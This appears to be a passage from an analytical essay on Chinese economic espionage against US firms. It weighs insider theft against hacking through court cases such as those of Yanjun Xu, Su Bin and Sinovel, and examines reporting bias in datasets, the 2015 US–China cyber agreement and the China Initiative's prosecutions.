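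His evidence is a series of case histories. He does not count thefts by method or compare losses from insiders with losses from hacking. The report's figure of about $120 million, in a case about coatings for food packaging, is what several companies had spent on developing the coatings, not what the theft cost them.

The main argument behind the ranking is that an employee who stays in place can keep giving China current information, while files from a single theft become outdated. Tromblay's best example is Dongfan "Greg" Chung, who worked for the aerospace company Rockwell, and later for Boeing, from 1973 to 2002. He offered to help a Chinese research institute as early as 1979. Chinese aviation organisations then sent him lecture topics and technical questions, including some about a space shuttle orbiter. In 2006, FBI agents searching his house found more than 250,000 pages from Boeing,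 Rockwell and other defence contractors, some in a crawl space. A judge convicted him of economic espionage in 2009.

But this argument compares Chung with employees who copy files and leave, not with hackers, who can also keep their access for years. US prosecutors alleged that APT10's campaigns ran from about 2006 to 2018. Chung's case is evidence that long access is valuable, whether an insider or a hacker has it.

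Other cases in the ITIF report suggest a better argument, that insiders can understand and explain what they take. Hao Zhang, an engineer at the chip company Skyworks, told an official at Tianjin University that he should stay in the United States long enough to "master the technology". He and Wei Pang, an engineer at the chip company Avago, then moved to China and joined a venture with the university to make filters for wireless devices. Avago discovered the theft only when Pang's former boss visited his laboratory in Tianjin and recognised the company's technology.

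Walter Liew, who sold DuPont's titanium dioxide process to the Pangang Group, also hired former DuPont employees to work on the designs. After he delivered one set, Pangang asked Tze Chao, who had spent 36 years at DuPont, to review it, and Chao drew on more of DuPont's secrets to suggest improvements. A hacker could have copied the drawings, but Pangang would still have needed someone who knew how to build the plant.

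Insiders may also have helped with some thefts that appear to be the work of outsiders. Mo Hailong was one of the men caught digging in American seed companies' fields. The locations of the test fields were not public, so the FBI suspected that he had learned them from several people inside the companies, but it never identified them.

### How an ordinary insider theft unfolds

Few insiders spy for decades as Chung did. More often, an employee decides to move to a competitor or start a business, copies files and leaves.

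Xiang Dong Yu worked for Ford for ten years. He copied about 4,000 company documents to an external hard drive and took them to a prospective employer in China. He later worked for Beijing Automotive, a Chinese carmaker. When he flew back to the United States, the FBI arrested him and found at least 41 Ford design specifications on a laptop that Beijing Automotive had issued to him. He pleaded guilty in 2010.

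Weibao Wang's case, as US authorities describe it, followed much the same course:

1. **Access.** In 2016 Apple hired Wang as a software engineer on a team that developed technology for self-driving cars.
2. **The job offer.** In late 2017 he accepted a post at the US subsidiary of a Chinese company working on self-driving cars. He waited more than four months before telling Apple.
3. **Copying.** In the days before he left Apple in April 2018, he accessed large amounts of confidential information.
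4. **The move to China.** He fled to Guangzhou and became an executive at a joint venture between the Chinese technology company Baidu and the carmaker Geely.

Tromblay suggests that the four-month delay could have given Wang time to learn what his new employer wanted. That is speculation, but the delay shows a weakness in a common precaution. The Cipher Brief cites a recommendation from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that companies review what employees did online in the 30 days before they leave. A 30-day review would have covered Wang's last days at Apple, but not the first three months after he accepted the other job.

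The copying is usually basic. In 45% of the 22 cases in that collection, current employees saved files to a USB drive or laptop or sent them as email attachments. In another 27%, the thief copied documents or carried them out of the office.

Some insiders have to get around security controls. Xiaorong You, a chemist at Coca-Cola, had access to several companies' secrets about food packaging coatings. According to ITIF, she agreed to pass them to a Chinese company that would pay her and help her win awards from Chinese government talent programmes. When she left Coca-Cola in August 2017, she signed a statement that she had kept no confidential information. That same month she opened secret files on a computer and photographed the screen, leaving no download for security software to detect. She then took a job at Eastman Chemical, partly to steal more. A jury convicted her in 2021 of economic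 espionage and other crimes.

Spotting the copying does not always stop it. GE's security staff learned in 2014 that Xiaoqing Zheng, the turbine engineer, had copied 19,020 files to a thumb drive, but he was still working at GE and taking files four years later.

A count of convictions can also miss insiders who reach China before they are arrested. Wang, the Apple engineer who did so, would be left out along with the hackers who never left China. The count would include Xiaolang Zhang, another Apple engineer, because he pleaded guilty in 2022. He had downloaded secrets from the self-driving car project in 2018 before a planned move to a Chinese electric carmaker.

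## The case that the two methods work together

Hackers and insiders can also work for the same people. In October 2018 US prosecutors charged two officers of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), along with hackers and company employees who worked for them. Chinese actors used both hacking and co-opted employees of the victim companies to steal commercial information, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*.

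On this view, Chinese services use whatever access is available, so dividing thefts into hacking and insider cases misdescribes how they work. The ITIF report on insiders also describes one coordinated system. The claim that the two methods work together could mean that a service switches methods from one target to the next, or that many thefts need both an insider and an intrusion. Court records contain good evidence of switching but very few combined operations.

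### The Jiangsu campaign against jet engine makers

The MSS branch in Jiangsu province wanted data on a turbofan engine for airliners that a French manufacturer was developing with an American partner. A Chinese state-owned aerospace company was also developing a comparable engine. The stolen data could have let Chinese companies build the same or a similar engine without much of the research cost, according to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2018) of ten people in San Diego. The charges are allegations, but part of the story also came out at the Ohio trial of Yanjun Xu, an officer in the same branch.

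Prosecutors say the hacking ran from January 2010 to May 2015. Zha Rong, a division director, and Chai Meng, a section chief, oversaw five hackers. The group first broke into Capstone Turbine, a gas turbine maker in Los Angeles, and later rigged its website to infect visitors' computers. They used a deceptive email to break into an Arizona company that made parts for the engine, and kept returning to one of its servers for 11 months. Liu Chunliang, who coordinated the other hackers, gave one of them his login and advised him on how to take data without being noticed.

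The group got into about 40 computer systems at a technology company in San Diego. It also hijacked the company's web addresses through an Australian registrar, using a method Liu had found in a news article about Syrian hackers.

The indictment lists 13 victim companies but names insiders at only one, the French manufacturer. The appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (Davis, 2024) identifies the manufacturer as Safran.

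### Two employees in Suzhou

Safran had an office in Suzhou, in Jiangsu province, where Tian Xi was a product manager and Gu Gen managed computer infrastructure and security. Both took instructions from an MSS officer whom the indictment does not name but who was almost certainly Xu. Trial evidence showed that Xu recruited insiders at the French company's site in China and told one of them to plant malicious software, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison for Espionage*.

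The officer met Tian at a Suzhou restaurant in mid-November 2013. Later that month he told Tian that he would "bring the horse" that night, meaning a Trojan horse, a type of malicious software. He asked Tian to take some visiting Frenchmen out to dinner, so that the officer could pretend to bump into them. In December he asked three times whether Tian had planted the Trojan horse.

Meanwhile, the hackers were trying to get in from outside. In January 2014 Gu told the officer that Safran was warning staff about a fake email disguised as a message from top management. When the officer asked Chai, he confirmed that his group had sent a fake email but said it was disguised as a message from network management.

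On 25 January Tian infected a company laptop from a USB drive and texted the officer, "The horse was planted this morning." According to the trial evidence, the target was a French employee who often travelled to the site, and the aim was to reach Safran's network in France.

Gu helped the hackers hide. In February US authorities noticed a Safran computer contacting a domain that the hackers controlled, and they alerted French officials. Safran asked Gu to investigate, not knowing that he was an informant for the spies. Gu told the officer, who told Chai, and within hours one of the hackers had deleted the domain.

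This is the clearest combined operation in these records. The officers supplied the software, Tian carried it into the office, and the hackers ran the domains it contacted. Tian may not have been necessary, because the fake emails might have worked without him. Prosecutors also did not describe any specific data leaving Safran. In September 2014 the hackers used one of Safran's web domains to infect an Oregon parts maker, and they stole its data until May 2015. It is unclear whether Tian's laptop made that possible.

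### The approach to a GE engineer

Xu relied on an employee alone when he tried to steal GE Aviation's technology for making engine fan blades and their casing from composite materials. No competitor had managed to copy the technology.

In March 2017 Chen Feng, who claimed to run the international exchange office at a Nanjing university, contacted the GE engineer David Zheng on LinkedIn and invited him to give a talk. (David Zheng is not Xiaoqing Zheng, the GE turbine engineer.) Before the trip, Zheng copied five restricted GE training files to his own computer without permission. In Nanjing, Chen introduced him to Xu, who called himself Qu Hui and claimed to work for a provincial science association. Zheng received $3,500 for the talk and his expenses.

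The FBI interviewed Zheng that November, and he agreed to cooperate. Early in 2018 Xu asked him for design information and then for a list of the files on his work computer. According to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2018) of Xu in Ohio, Xu called the listed files "pretty good stuff" and asked Zheng to bring the computer to Europe. Belgian police arrested Xu when he arrived for the meeting in April. He was carrying $7,000 in envelopes and blank memory cards.

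A jury convicted Xu on all four counts in November 2021. The judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison, and Davis and two other judges upheld the conviction and sentence in August 2024.

Xu did not need every visitor to cooperate. According to the Justice Department, while MSS officers took visiting aviation employees to dinner, others hacked or copied the computers in the employees' hotel rooms. These intrusions depended on a recruiter's methods, including an invitation, paid travel and a long meal.

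Xu also relied on Chinese aviation experts. They met him before a visit to learn which technology he was after, met the visitor during the trip, and afterwards judged what the information was worth and what to ask for next.

### Su Bin's guidance to military hackers

Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aviation industry, guided hackers in a similar way. From October 2008 to March 2014, he worked with two people in China to steal files from Boeing and other American defence contractors about the C-17 transport plane and fighter jets. Prosecutors identified the two as Chinese military officers.

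The Justice Department's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors* (2016) summarises the plea agreement in which Su admitted his part. He emailed the officers about which people, companies and technologies to target. One of them broke in and sent back lists of the files he could reach. Su told him which to steal, then translated some of the stolen files into Chinese. All three wrote reports on the value of the material.

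One of these lists was 1,467 pages long, and Su highlighted 146 files and folders on it. He also showed stolen C-17 files to experts in China. One of the officers claimed to have taken 85,000 files on the C-17.

At sentencing, Su argued that his role was minor because the officers could have managed without him. Justice Department prosecutors replied in *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016) that the hacker had depended on Su to pick the victims and the files, and to explain why the material mattered. They had a reason to stress his role, since they wanted a 57-month prison sentence and he wanted 30 months. He got 46, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*. Even so, the highlighted list is good evidence that he chose many of the files.

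Su's case was an intrusion that depended on an outside expert rather than an insider, since prosecutors did not claim that he had legitimate access to Boeing's files. Most of the stolen material was military, although prosecutors argued that at least two of the documents were also trade secrets. One was an F-35 fighter test plan that had taken skilled staff nearly 60,000 hours to produce.

### Sinovel and AMSC

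The theft from the American company AMSC (formerly American Superconductor) involved both methods at different times. AMSC made the electronics and software that controlled wind turbines built by the Chinese manufacturer Sinovel. AMSC's chief executive, Daniel McGahn, told Stahl (2016), in *The Great Brain Robbery*, that the company had kept the code off the internet. He believed that Sinovel had tried to reverse-engineer the software but could not get past the encryption.

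The *Brand Protection Stories Podcast*, from Michigan State University's anti-counterfeiting centre, A-CAPP, reports that Sinovel tried to "hack" the software in 2010. That may mean cracking the copies in its own turbines rather than breaking into AMSC's network.

Sinovel then turned to someone who already had access. Two of its managers used a $1.7 million contract to recruit Dejan Karabasevic, who headed a department at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary. On 7 March 2011 he secretly downloaded the source code from an AMSC computer in Wisconsin to one in Austria. AMSC discovered the theft when Sinovel turbines kept spinning after a software test should have stopped them. The turbines were running a version of the software that AMSC had not yet released.

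A US jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018 of trade secret theft, conspiracy and wire fraud. The court put AMSC's losses at more than $550 million, according to the Justice Department's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*.

Hackers broke into AMSC's network only after it sued Sinovel in China. Thirteen people at the company received an email that seemed to come from a board member, and a few opened the attachment. Investigators from CrowdStrike, a security firm AMSC had hired, told Stahl that the hackers belonged to the Chinese military's Unit 61398. Based on who received the email, they thought the hackers wanted AMSC's legal strategy as well as its code. These are the investigators' conclusions, not court findings, and they do not show that Sinovel asked for the intrusion.

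AMSC suffered an insider theft and then an intrusion. By the strict definition, this was not a combined operation, because Karabasevic could copy the code without a hacker and the hackers could get in without his help.

### Who did what

| Theft or attempt | Who supplied access | Who chose the target | Who moved the data | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safran, through Suzhou | Tian, using the officers' software | MSS officers | Hackers, if any data left | Combined |
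| Other companies in the Jiangsu campaign | Hackers | Apparently MSS officers | Hackers | Intrusion |
| GE fan blades | David Zheng | Xu and colleagues | Zheng, under FBI direction | Insider (attempt) |
| Military aircraft files | Military hackers | Su Bin | Military hackers | Intrusion |
| AMSC source code | Karabasevic | Sinovel managers | Karabasevic | Insider |
| AMSC, after the lawsuit | Hackers | Unknown | Hackers, if any data left | Intrusion |

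The labels "insider" and "intrusion" depend on who supplied access, but wherever we know who chose the target, it was someone else. The label "hacking" leaves out Su Bin, who chose targets in one case, and "insider" leaves out Sinovel's managers, who chose the target in another. The best argument against dividing cases into these two types is that each label describes only part of the theft.

### How often both methods appear

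These records contain one combined operation by the strict definition, the one at Safran. That is equivalent to 0.4% of the 224 entries in the CSIS survey. If we also count the Su Bin and AMSC cases, which involved both hackers and human helpers or recruits, the total is three, or 1.3%.

If CSIS's 54% applies to the whole list, about 121 of the entries concern commercial technology, and the one known combined operation makes up 0.8% of them. The share is higher only when the count is narrowed to a group that includes that case. Safran was one of the 13 companies in the San Diego indictment (8%), and the Jiangsu hacking campaign is one of the 11 thefts in the strict recount of CSIS's 2018 entries (9%).

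The count of combined operations is a minimum, for several reasons:

- **Charges cover only part of a story.** Prosecutors include what they can prove and what the offence requires. The San Diego indictment charges only computer crimes and leaves out the attempt on GE. The Ohio indictment's account of Xu's conspiracy covers his approaches to experts and does not mention the malicious software in Suzhou. Anyone who read only one of them would see either a hacking campaign or a recruiter. The evidence at Xu's trial connected the two, but he was the first Chinese intelligence officer to be extradited to the United States for trial, so such evidence is rare.
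- **Prosecutors may not need to find the link.** In August 2024 another appeals court ruled that economic espionage does not require proof that a foreign government directed or coordinated the theft, as Bloomberg Law's *Ex-GE Engineer’s Economic Espionage Conviction Withstands Appeal* (2024) reported. Prosecutors can therefore convict an insider without establishing whether an officer or a hacker was also involved.
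- **Datasets usually give each entry one label.** The CSIS entry for the October 2018 indictment mentions officers and hackers but not Tian or Gu. The survey also excludes spying on other countries, so what the two men did to a French company would not have qualified for an entry of its own.
- **Inside help is easy to miss.** If investigators had not learned about Gu, the deletion of the domain would have looked like good luck or good timing by the hackers. In Su's case, investigators could not even tell which company's computers some of the stolen files had come from.

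But the number of known combined operations is a minimum only for how many occurred, not for their share of all thefts. Ordinary hacks and insider thefts also go undetected, and counting them might lower the share. And for combined operations to make up even 10% of the CSIS list, about 21 more of its entries would have to conceal one.

### Insiders with no known handler

Critics of this view can reply that most prosecuted insiders show no link to a hacker or an intelligence officer. Xiang Dong Yu, for example, took Ford's files to a prospective employer. Most insiders in the study of 102 successful prosecutions acted alone, and few defendants in Kim's data faced economic espionage charges.

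The same difference came up in Xu's appeal, where he complained that other people convicted of stealing trade secrets had received shorter sentences. Davis answered that the defendants Xu cited "were all company insiders", whereas Xu was a spy who had targeted foreign companies for five years.

The record does not give a direct count of insiders who had handlers, because prosecutors may have missed some handlers or had no need to mention them. But the lack of any mention of a handler is not evidence that there was one, and a job offer or the thief's own company in China is enough to explain most of these cases.

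The idea of a flexible service therefore fits the Jiangsu branch much better than Chinese economic espionage as a whole. The branch's officers used hackers against parts makers, an engineer against GE, and both methods against Safran. Even there, control was loose. Prosecutors allege that one of the hackers, Zhang Zhang-Gui, gave some of the group's malware to a friend, who used it against the San Diego technology company for his own crimes.

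## Whether the counts show what China does or what gets noticed

Every figure so far depends on thefts that somebody noticed and made public. If investigators find hackers more easily than dishonest employees, even a carefully compiled list of known incidents will overstate the share of thefts done by hacking. A list of convictions will understate it, because Chinese hackers rarely stand trial in America. This is reporting bias, which arises when one method is more likely than another to be detected, made public or charged. It could explain most of the disagreement between the CSIS survey and the study of prosecutions, or only a little.

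### The arithmetic of reporting bias

The effect on a count follows a simple formula, in which both ratios are of intrusions to insider thefts:

Observed ratio = true ratio × (chance that an intrusion enters the record ÷ chance that an insider theft does)

Suppose hackers and insiders each commit 100 thefts. If 30 of the intrusions and 10 of the insider thefts become public, the record will contain three intrusions for every insider theft, although the true ratio is one to one.

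Hacking accounted for 46% of the CSIS survey and everything else for 54%, a ratio of 0.85. The prosecution study had about 17 outsiders for every 83 insiders, a ratio of 0.20, or about a quarter of the CSIS ratio. The real gap is wider, because at most 12 of the study's outsiders could have been hackers. Twelve hackers to 85 insiders is a ratio of 0.14, about a sixth of the CSIS ratio.

If the two sources drew on the same thefts, the true ratio would be the same for both, so reporting bias would have to account for the whole fourfold difference between them. Even then, the formula would not give the true ratio, because several combinations of biases fit the published figures equally well.

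| An intrusion's chance of entering the CSIS list, compared with an insider theft's | An intrusion's chance of ending in a conviction, compared with an insider theft's | True share of intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Four times | Equal | 17% |
| Twice | Half | 29% |
| Equal | A quarter | 45% |
| Half | An eighth | 62% |

In the first row, the court cases reflect the true mix of insiders and hackers, and CSIS greatly overcounts hackers. In the third row, CSIS has the mix right, and the court cases leave out most of the hackers.

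The two sources counted different thefts. CSIS included spying on governments and the theft of personal data, while the prosecution study covered trade secret thefts, whoever benefited, and ended in 2014. It also left out hackers whom prosecutors charged under computer crime laws, as they did with APT10. These differences account for some of the factor of four, but nobody can say how much. The 54 in the CSIS odds also includes some people who weren't insiders, such as the seed thieves, who had no legitimate access.

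### How each kind of theft comes to light

An insider case usually starts with the victim, as it did at AMSC and Avago, which discovered that others had their technology. The company then has to call the FBI, agents have to connect the stolen files to a particular person, and prosecutors have to show that the files held trade secrets. The suspect must also be somewhere the police can arrest him. If any of these conditions isn't met, the theft will not appear among the convictions, although the company may still sue.

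Intrusions often become public through security firms. A firm that protects many companies can recognise the same tools in several networks, trace them to one group, and publish its findings without naming a victim or a hacker. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that the security firm believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests. FireEye explained that it never had a "smoking gun" and relied on clues such as the language settings in malicious software and the hours when the hackers worked.

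Governments sometimes indict the hackers, but these cases seldom go to trial. In *A New Old Threat*, a policy brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal and Laskai saw little chance of trying indicted hackers unless they travel or are lured to a country that will extradite them. An intrusion can therefore be counted as an incident because a security firm reported it, but it will almost never appear in a list of convictions.

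The need to identify the hackers, however, makes the counts understate hacking, because an intrusion that nobody can trace will not appear on a list of Chinese espionage. An employee whom the police catch has a name, a work history and often a plane ticket, so investigators can usually tell where the files were going.

Disclosure laws also affect which thefts become public. American states generally require companies to notify people whose personal data has been stolen, but no comparable general law requires companies to disclose the theft of a design. This helps explain why the CSIS list contains so many thefts of patient, customer and employee records. The extra publicity that hacking gets is probably smaller for thefts of company technology than for espionage as a whole.

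### Thefts that companies keep to themselves

Nobody has a reliable count of the thefts that companies never disclose. A company may fear that an announcement will worry investors or help a competitor, and one that sells in China may not want to accuse anyone there. Small companies may not know they have lost anything. Segal and Laskai doubted that start-ups in fields such as artificial intelligence (AI) and semiconductors had the money or expertise to protect themselves.

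The limited evidence suggests that much of the espionage remains hidden. In January 2010 Google announced that hackers had entered its networks and those of more than 30 other American companies. The CSIS entry for the campaign names only Google. If Google had kept quiet, the whole campaign might have stayed out of the public record for longer, or permanently.

FireEye counted 262 successful break-ins by the 72 groups it tracked between early 2013 and May 2016, including 182 at American organisations. It described corporate victims in terms such as "a U.S. high-tech corporation". For roughly the first two years of that period, up to March 2015, the CSIS list has 17 entries that involve hackers, several of which concern government agencies or personal records. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because FireEye counted break-ins and a single CSIS entry can cover many victims, as one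 of the 17 does with 115. But a researcher who relied on public sources could not have listed each of FireEye's victims separately, because their identities are not public.

The FBI also knows about many suspected thefts that never become public cases. Its director, Christopher Wray, said in February 2020 that the bureau had about 1,000 investigations into attempted theft of American technology by China, according to Lewis's *Criminalizing China*. A month later the Justice Department published 39 examples of China-related cases since April 2018. By June Wray was citing more than 2,000 investigations, but that figure covered all active investigations with a link to the Chinese government, so the number of technology cases had not necessarily doubled. The gap between 1,000 and 39 suggests that the public cases are a small selection, but it doesn't show how often insider thefts go unreported,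 because many investigations find no crime and some concern hackers.

### The 2015 agreement

One way to test the counts is to check them against a sudden change in Chinese hacking. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal secrets for commercial advantage, or knowingly help anyone else do so. The promise did not cover recruiting company insiders or hacking for national security.

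In the CSIS survey, known incidents fell sharply after the agreement, then rose again within a year. If the survey closely tracks Chinese behaviour, other observers should have seen the fall and the rise at about the same times.

They certainly saw a fall. FireEye charted how many break-ins were active each month. The figures below come from FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), Segal and Laskai, and *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (Chua, 2017), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant who read values off the chart.

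| Month | Active break-ins |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | About 60 |
| April 2014 | More than 70 |
| December 2014 | About 35 |
| August 2015 | About 15 |
| September 2015 | About 10 |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 |

About four-fifths of the fall from the April 2014 peak had happened by August 2015, the month before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have caused that part. The negotiations and the threat of sanctions that summer may have contributed towards the end of that period. FireEye also credited Xi's reorganisation of the military, his campaign against officials who used state resources for private gain, and the publicity that followed the exposure of Unit 61398 in 2013. John Carlin, who led the Justice Department's work against economic espionage, instead pointed to its 2014 indictment of five hackers from that unit, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*.

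Chua argued that the agreement sped up a decline that was already under way. The number of active break-ins fell by 57% between December 2014 and August 2015, and by 70% between September 2015 and May 2016. But the first drop was 20 break-ins and the second only seven. If FireEye had found two more in May 2016, the second drop would have been 50%, and the decline would have appeared to slow.

FireEye's chart must have counted a long intrusion again in every month that it lasted, because if all of the roughly 60 break-ins each month had been new, the total would have passed 262 within five months. Some of the fall could therefore mean that companies were finding and removing hackers sooner, even if the hackers were trying as hard as before. FireEye could also see only what its own customers, investigations and software revealed.

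Other observers with different customers and sources agreed about the direction, though:

- **Symantec** reported in 2017 that it was detecting much less Chinese espionage software than before the agreement.
- **CrowdStrike**, a rival of FireEye, reported continued Chinese attacks in October 2015, only weeks after the agreement. A year later its chief technology officer, Dmitri Alperovitch, called the decline "the biggest success we've had in this arena in 30 years".
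- **Verizon's** annual reports had 548 cyber espionage incidents for 2014, 247 for 2015 and 328 for 2016. These came from all countries, so they are only loosely relevant.
- **Hackmageddon**, a public log of cyberattacks worldwide, shows no fall at all. Its monthly average rose from 73 in 2014 to 85 in 2015 and 89 in 2016. But it includes every kind of attack from every country, and a drop in Chinese espionage could easily disappear in it.

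Chua collected all four. The best evidence comes from US intelligence, which can watch foreign hackers in ways that a private firm cannot. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (July 2018) described Chinese activity as continuing "at lower volumes" than before the September 2015 agreement. That November, according to VentureBeat's *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement*, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since the agreement, though he believed China was violating it.

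### When did hacking recover?

The timing of the recovery fits the CSIS survey much less well. The survey implies that the recovery began before the end of September 2016, but in October of that year Alperovitch made his remark about the greatest success in 30 years. Segal and Laskai, writing about two years later, described a "three-year hiatus" and dated the new attacks on American companies to the previous year.

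The Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Update Concerning China’s Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) also placed the resurgence in 2017 and 2018. It cited CrowdStrike, which saw Chinese hacking gain in pace and volume, and FireEye, which saw dormant groups return. The trade office had just imposed tariffs partly because of Chinese hacking, so it had a reason to emphasise any increase. But its account is compatible with Joyce's, because hacking could have risen from its low point and still been well below its 2014 level.

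Publicity probably explains part of the earlier recovery in the CSIS survey. The chart covers all known espionage, including cases against individuals, and CSIS often dated entries by when an accusation became public. A batch of indictments for old thefts would raise the line even if there were no new hacking.

The actual fall may also have been smaller than it appeared. Segal and Laskai suggested that Beijing might have moved the work from "relatively noisy" military hackers to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security to avoid getting caught. The trade office cited experts who saw Chinese hackers using generic tools that left few distinctive traces. APT10's campaign against service providers, which prosecutors say began in about 2014, continued through the supposed lull. Because each provider had many clients, the number of companies that lost data may have fallen less than the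 number of break-ins.

Chua replied that Chinese hackers had not become noticeably more sophisticated. His main example was APT3, which in 2016 still relied on known weaknesses in Internet Explorer and Flash. One group is weak evidence, and analysts would more easily detect a group that kept its old methods than one that changed them.

Even so, the simplest reading is that China hacked fewer American companies for some years. If the hacking had only become harder to detect, it would have had to escape several competing security firms and the National Security Agency at once. Observers disagree more about whether China kept its promise, largely because they define the promise differently. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* found limited evidence of intrusions that plainly broke the agreement's terms. Segal (2018) reported that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute had concluded,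 in the same year as Joyce, that China was clearly or probably in breach. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center found that most detected Chinese operations against American private industry focused on defence contractors and on technology and communications firms that serve governments and private networks. Stealing from these companies may count as national security spying, which the agreement allowed, even though they still lose their designs.

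This episode also means that no single ratio of hacking to insider theft holds for the whole period. If insider thefts had stayed constant while intrusions fell by 90%, a hacking share of 46% would have dropped to 8%. This is only an illustration, because nobody measured insider thefts in a comparable way, and Chinese services may have recruited more people when they hacked less. Prosecutors say the Jiangsu branch's hacking of jet engine makers ended in May 2015. Its approach to the GE Aviation engineer began in 2017, but it had been recruiting insiders in Suzhou since 2013, so it did not simply switch from hacking to recruitment.

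### The China Initiative

Prosecutors' attention can also change a count. On 1 November 2018, a week before Joyce described the fall in hacking, Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative and said Chinese economic espionage was increasing rapidly. The Justice Department ended the programme in February 2022.

In a summary of the programme, the Department of Justice (2020) said that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged a benefit to the Chinese state, and that around 60% of trade secret cases had "at least some nexus to China". A year earlier, officials had given higher figures for indictments since 2011, more than 90% and more than two-thirds respectively, according to *Trial of Houston businessman stirs debate over U.S. crackdown* (Hsu and Nakashima, 2019).

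Both sets of figures are well above Kim's, in which 46% of defendants were accused of stealing for China. Kim's data went back to 1996, when fewer cases involved China, and he counted defendants rather than cases. "Some nexus" is also a looser test than an intended Chinese beneficiary. All of these figures are shares of prosecutions, and none of them shows how the secrets were taken.

China-related prosecutions had been increasing long before the programme began. In Stanford SCCEI's data on 253 cases under the Economic Espionage Act, people with Chinese names made up 18% of defendants from 1996 to 2008 and more than half from 2009 to 2021. Hsu and Nakashima reported that Syracuse University's case-tracking centre counted 22 prosecutions under the Act between 2013 and April 2019, more than twice as many as in the previous seven years. The centre must use a narrower definition than Stanford,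 because its total is so much lower. Perhaps it counts only cases in which the Act supplied the main charge.

More Chinese theft would produce such a rise, but so would more effort by the FBI. CSIS noted a similar problem with its own list, since the US government became more willing to name China publicly from the end of the Bush administration. The kinds of case prosecutors brought are more revealing than the total. One of the programme's stated goals was a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", such as researchers in laboratories and universities. If investigators examine more professors, they will find more unreported grants and foreign jobs, whether or not anyone has stolen a secret.

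The Justice Department's summary lists 22 China-related announcements dated 28 January to 28 July 2020. Two concern telecommunications licences rather than prosecutions. The table below sorts the other 20, and its last column counts three announcements about the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber as one case.

| Main allegation | Announcements | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Tax, visa, grant or other fraud, or false statements, mostly by researchers | 11 | 9 |
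| Trade secret theft or economic espionage, without hacking | 4 | 4 |
| Hacking | 2 | 2 |
| Acting as a Chinese agent | 2 | 2 |
| Smuggling research material | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 18 |

Half of the cases were about fraud, taxes, visas or false statements. Fewer than a quarter were about stealing trade secrets without hacking. MIT Technology Review also reported that only some of the programme's cases involved charges under the Economic Espionage Act, while others involved grant fraud or lying on visa applications. The legal scholar Rowe examined the prosecutions of professors and found that none of the professors were charged with economic espionage, although almost all were convicted of other offences.

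Cases that involve neither hacking nor trade secret theft can badly distort a comparison of methods. Hacking accounts for two of the 18 cases, or 11%, but its share rises to 33% if we count only hacking and trade secret cases. Treating every "China Initiative" defendant as an insider thief therefore greatly overstates the insider share. Yet hacking looks small here only because each case counts once, however many victims it involves. In one of the hacking cases, prosecutors accused two men of breaking into hundreds of companies and other organisations.

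### Prosecutions since 2022

Several prominent insider cases have continued since the China Initiative ended, which suggests that the initiative didn't create most of them. Hytera's guilty plea became public in 2025. In 2026 juries convicted Linwei Ding of stealing Google's AI secrets and Huawei of conspiring to steal trade secrets. Prosecutors also kept bringing hacking charges, against seven APT31 hackers in 2024 and against 12 Chinese nationals, including i-Soon employees, in 2025.

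These cases still show the old difference between the methods. The plea and the verdicts involved an employee in California and two companies that do business in the United States, while the hacking charges named many defendants in China. A count of convictions from these years would again include insiders and companies but few hackers, and a count of people charged would include far more hackers than insiders.

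Recent case outcomes also say little about recent behaviour. Hytera pleaded guilty about 18 years after it began recruiting Motorola's engineers, and the case against the Pangang companies was 15 years old when prosecutors abandoned it. These are well-known cases rather than a full count, so they cannot show whether insider prosecutions have become more or less common since 2022.

### A range for thefts of company technology

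Given some assumptions, the evidence supports a rough range for the mix of hacking and insider theft. The estimate below counts separate thefts and campaigns, so a campaign against 45 companies counts once. It starts from the strict recount of the CSIS entries for 2018, which gives five hacks and six thefts by human methods, or 0.83 hacks for each such theft. It assumes that 2018 was a fairly typical year and treats all human methods as insider theft, which slightly overstates the insider share.

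The crucial assumption is about reporting bias. Suppose that an intrusion was somewhere between half as likely and three times as likely as an insider theft to enter the CSIS list. These limits are judgements, but there are reasons for them:

- **Up to three times as likely.** Security firms can publicise a hack without an arrest, and CSIS left out more than 1,200 lawsuits, in which insider thefts often surface. Adding even a tenth of those suits as insider thefts would correspond to a factor of two, and some insider thefts never reach a court at all.
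- **As little as half as likely.** The Ministry of State Security's hackers may be harder to detect than the military's were, and analysts cannot always trace an intrusion to China. A company can also keep quiet about a hack more easily than about an employee whom the FBI has arrested.

| Assumption about the CSIS list | True ratio of intrusions to insider thefts | Intrusions | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
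| Intrusions three times as likely to appear | 0.28 | 22% | 78% |
| Both equally likely to appear | 0.83 | 45% | 55% |
| Intrusions half as likely to appear | 1.67 | 63% | 37% |

A defensible range is therefore that intrusions account for between about a fifth and just under two-thirds of separate thefts and campaigns, so either intrusions or insiders could be the more common method. The middle row's position does not make it more likely than its neighbours. Allowing for the other reasonable ways of sorting the 2018 entries would widen the range to between 9% and 73%.

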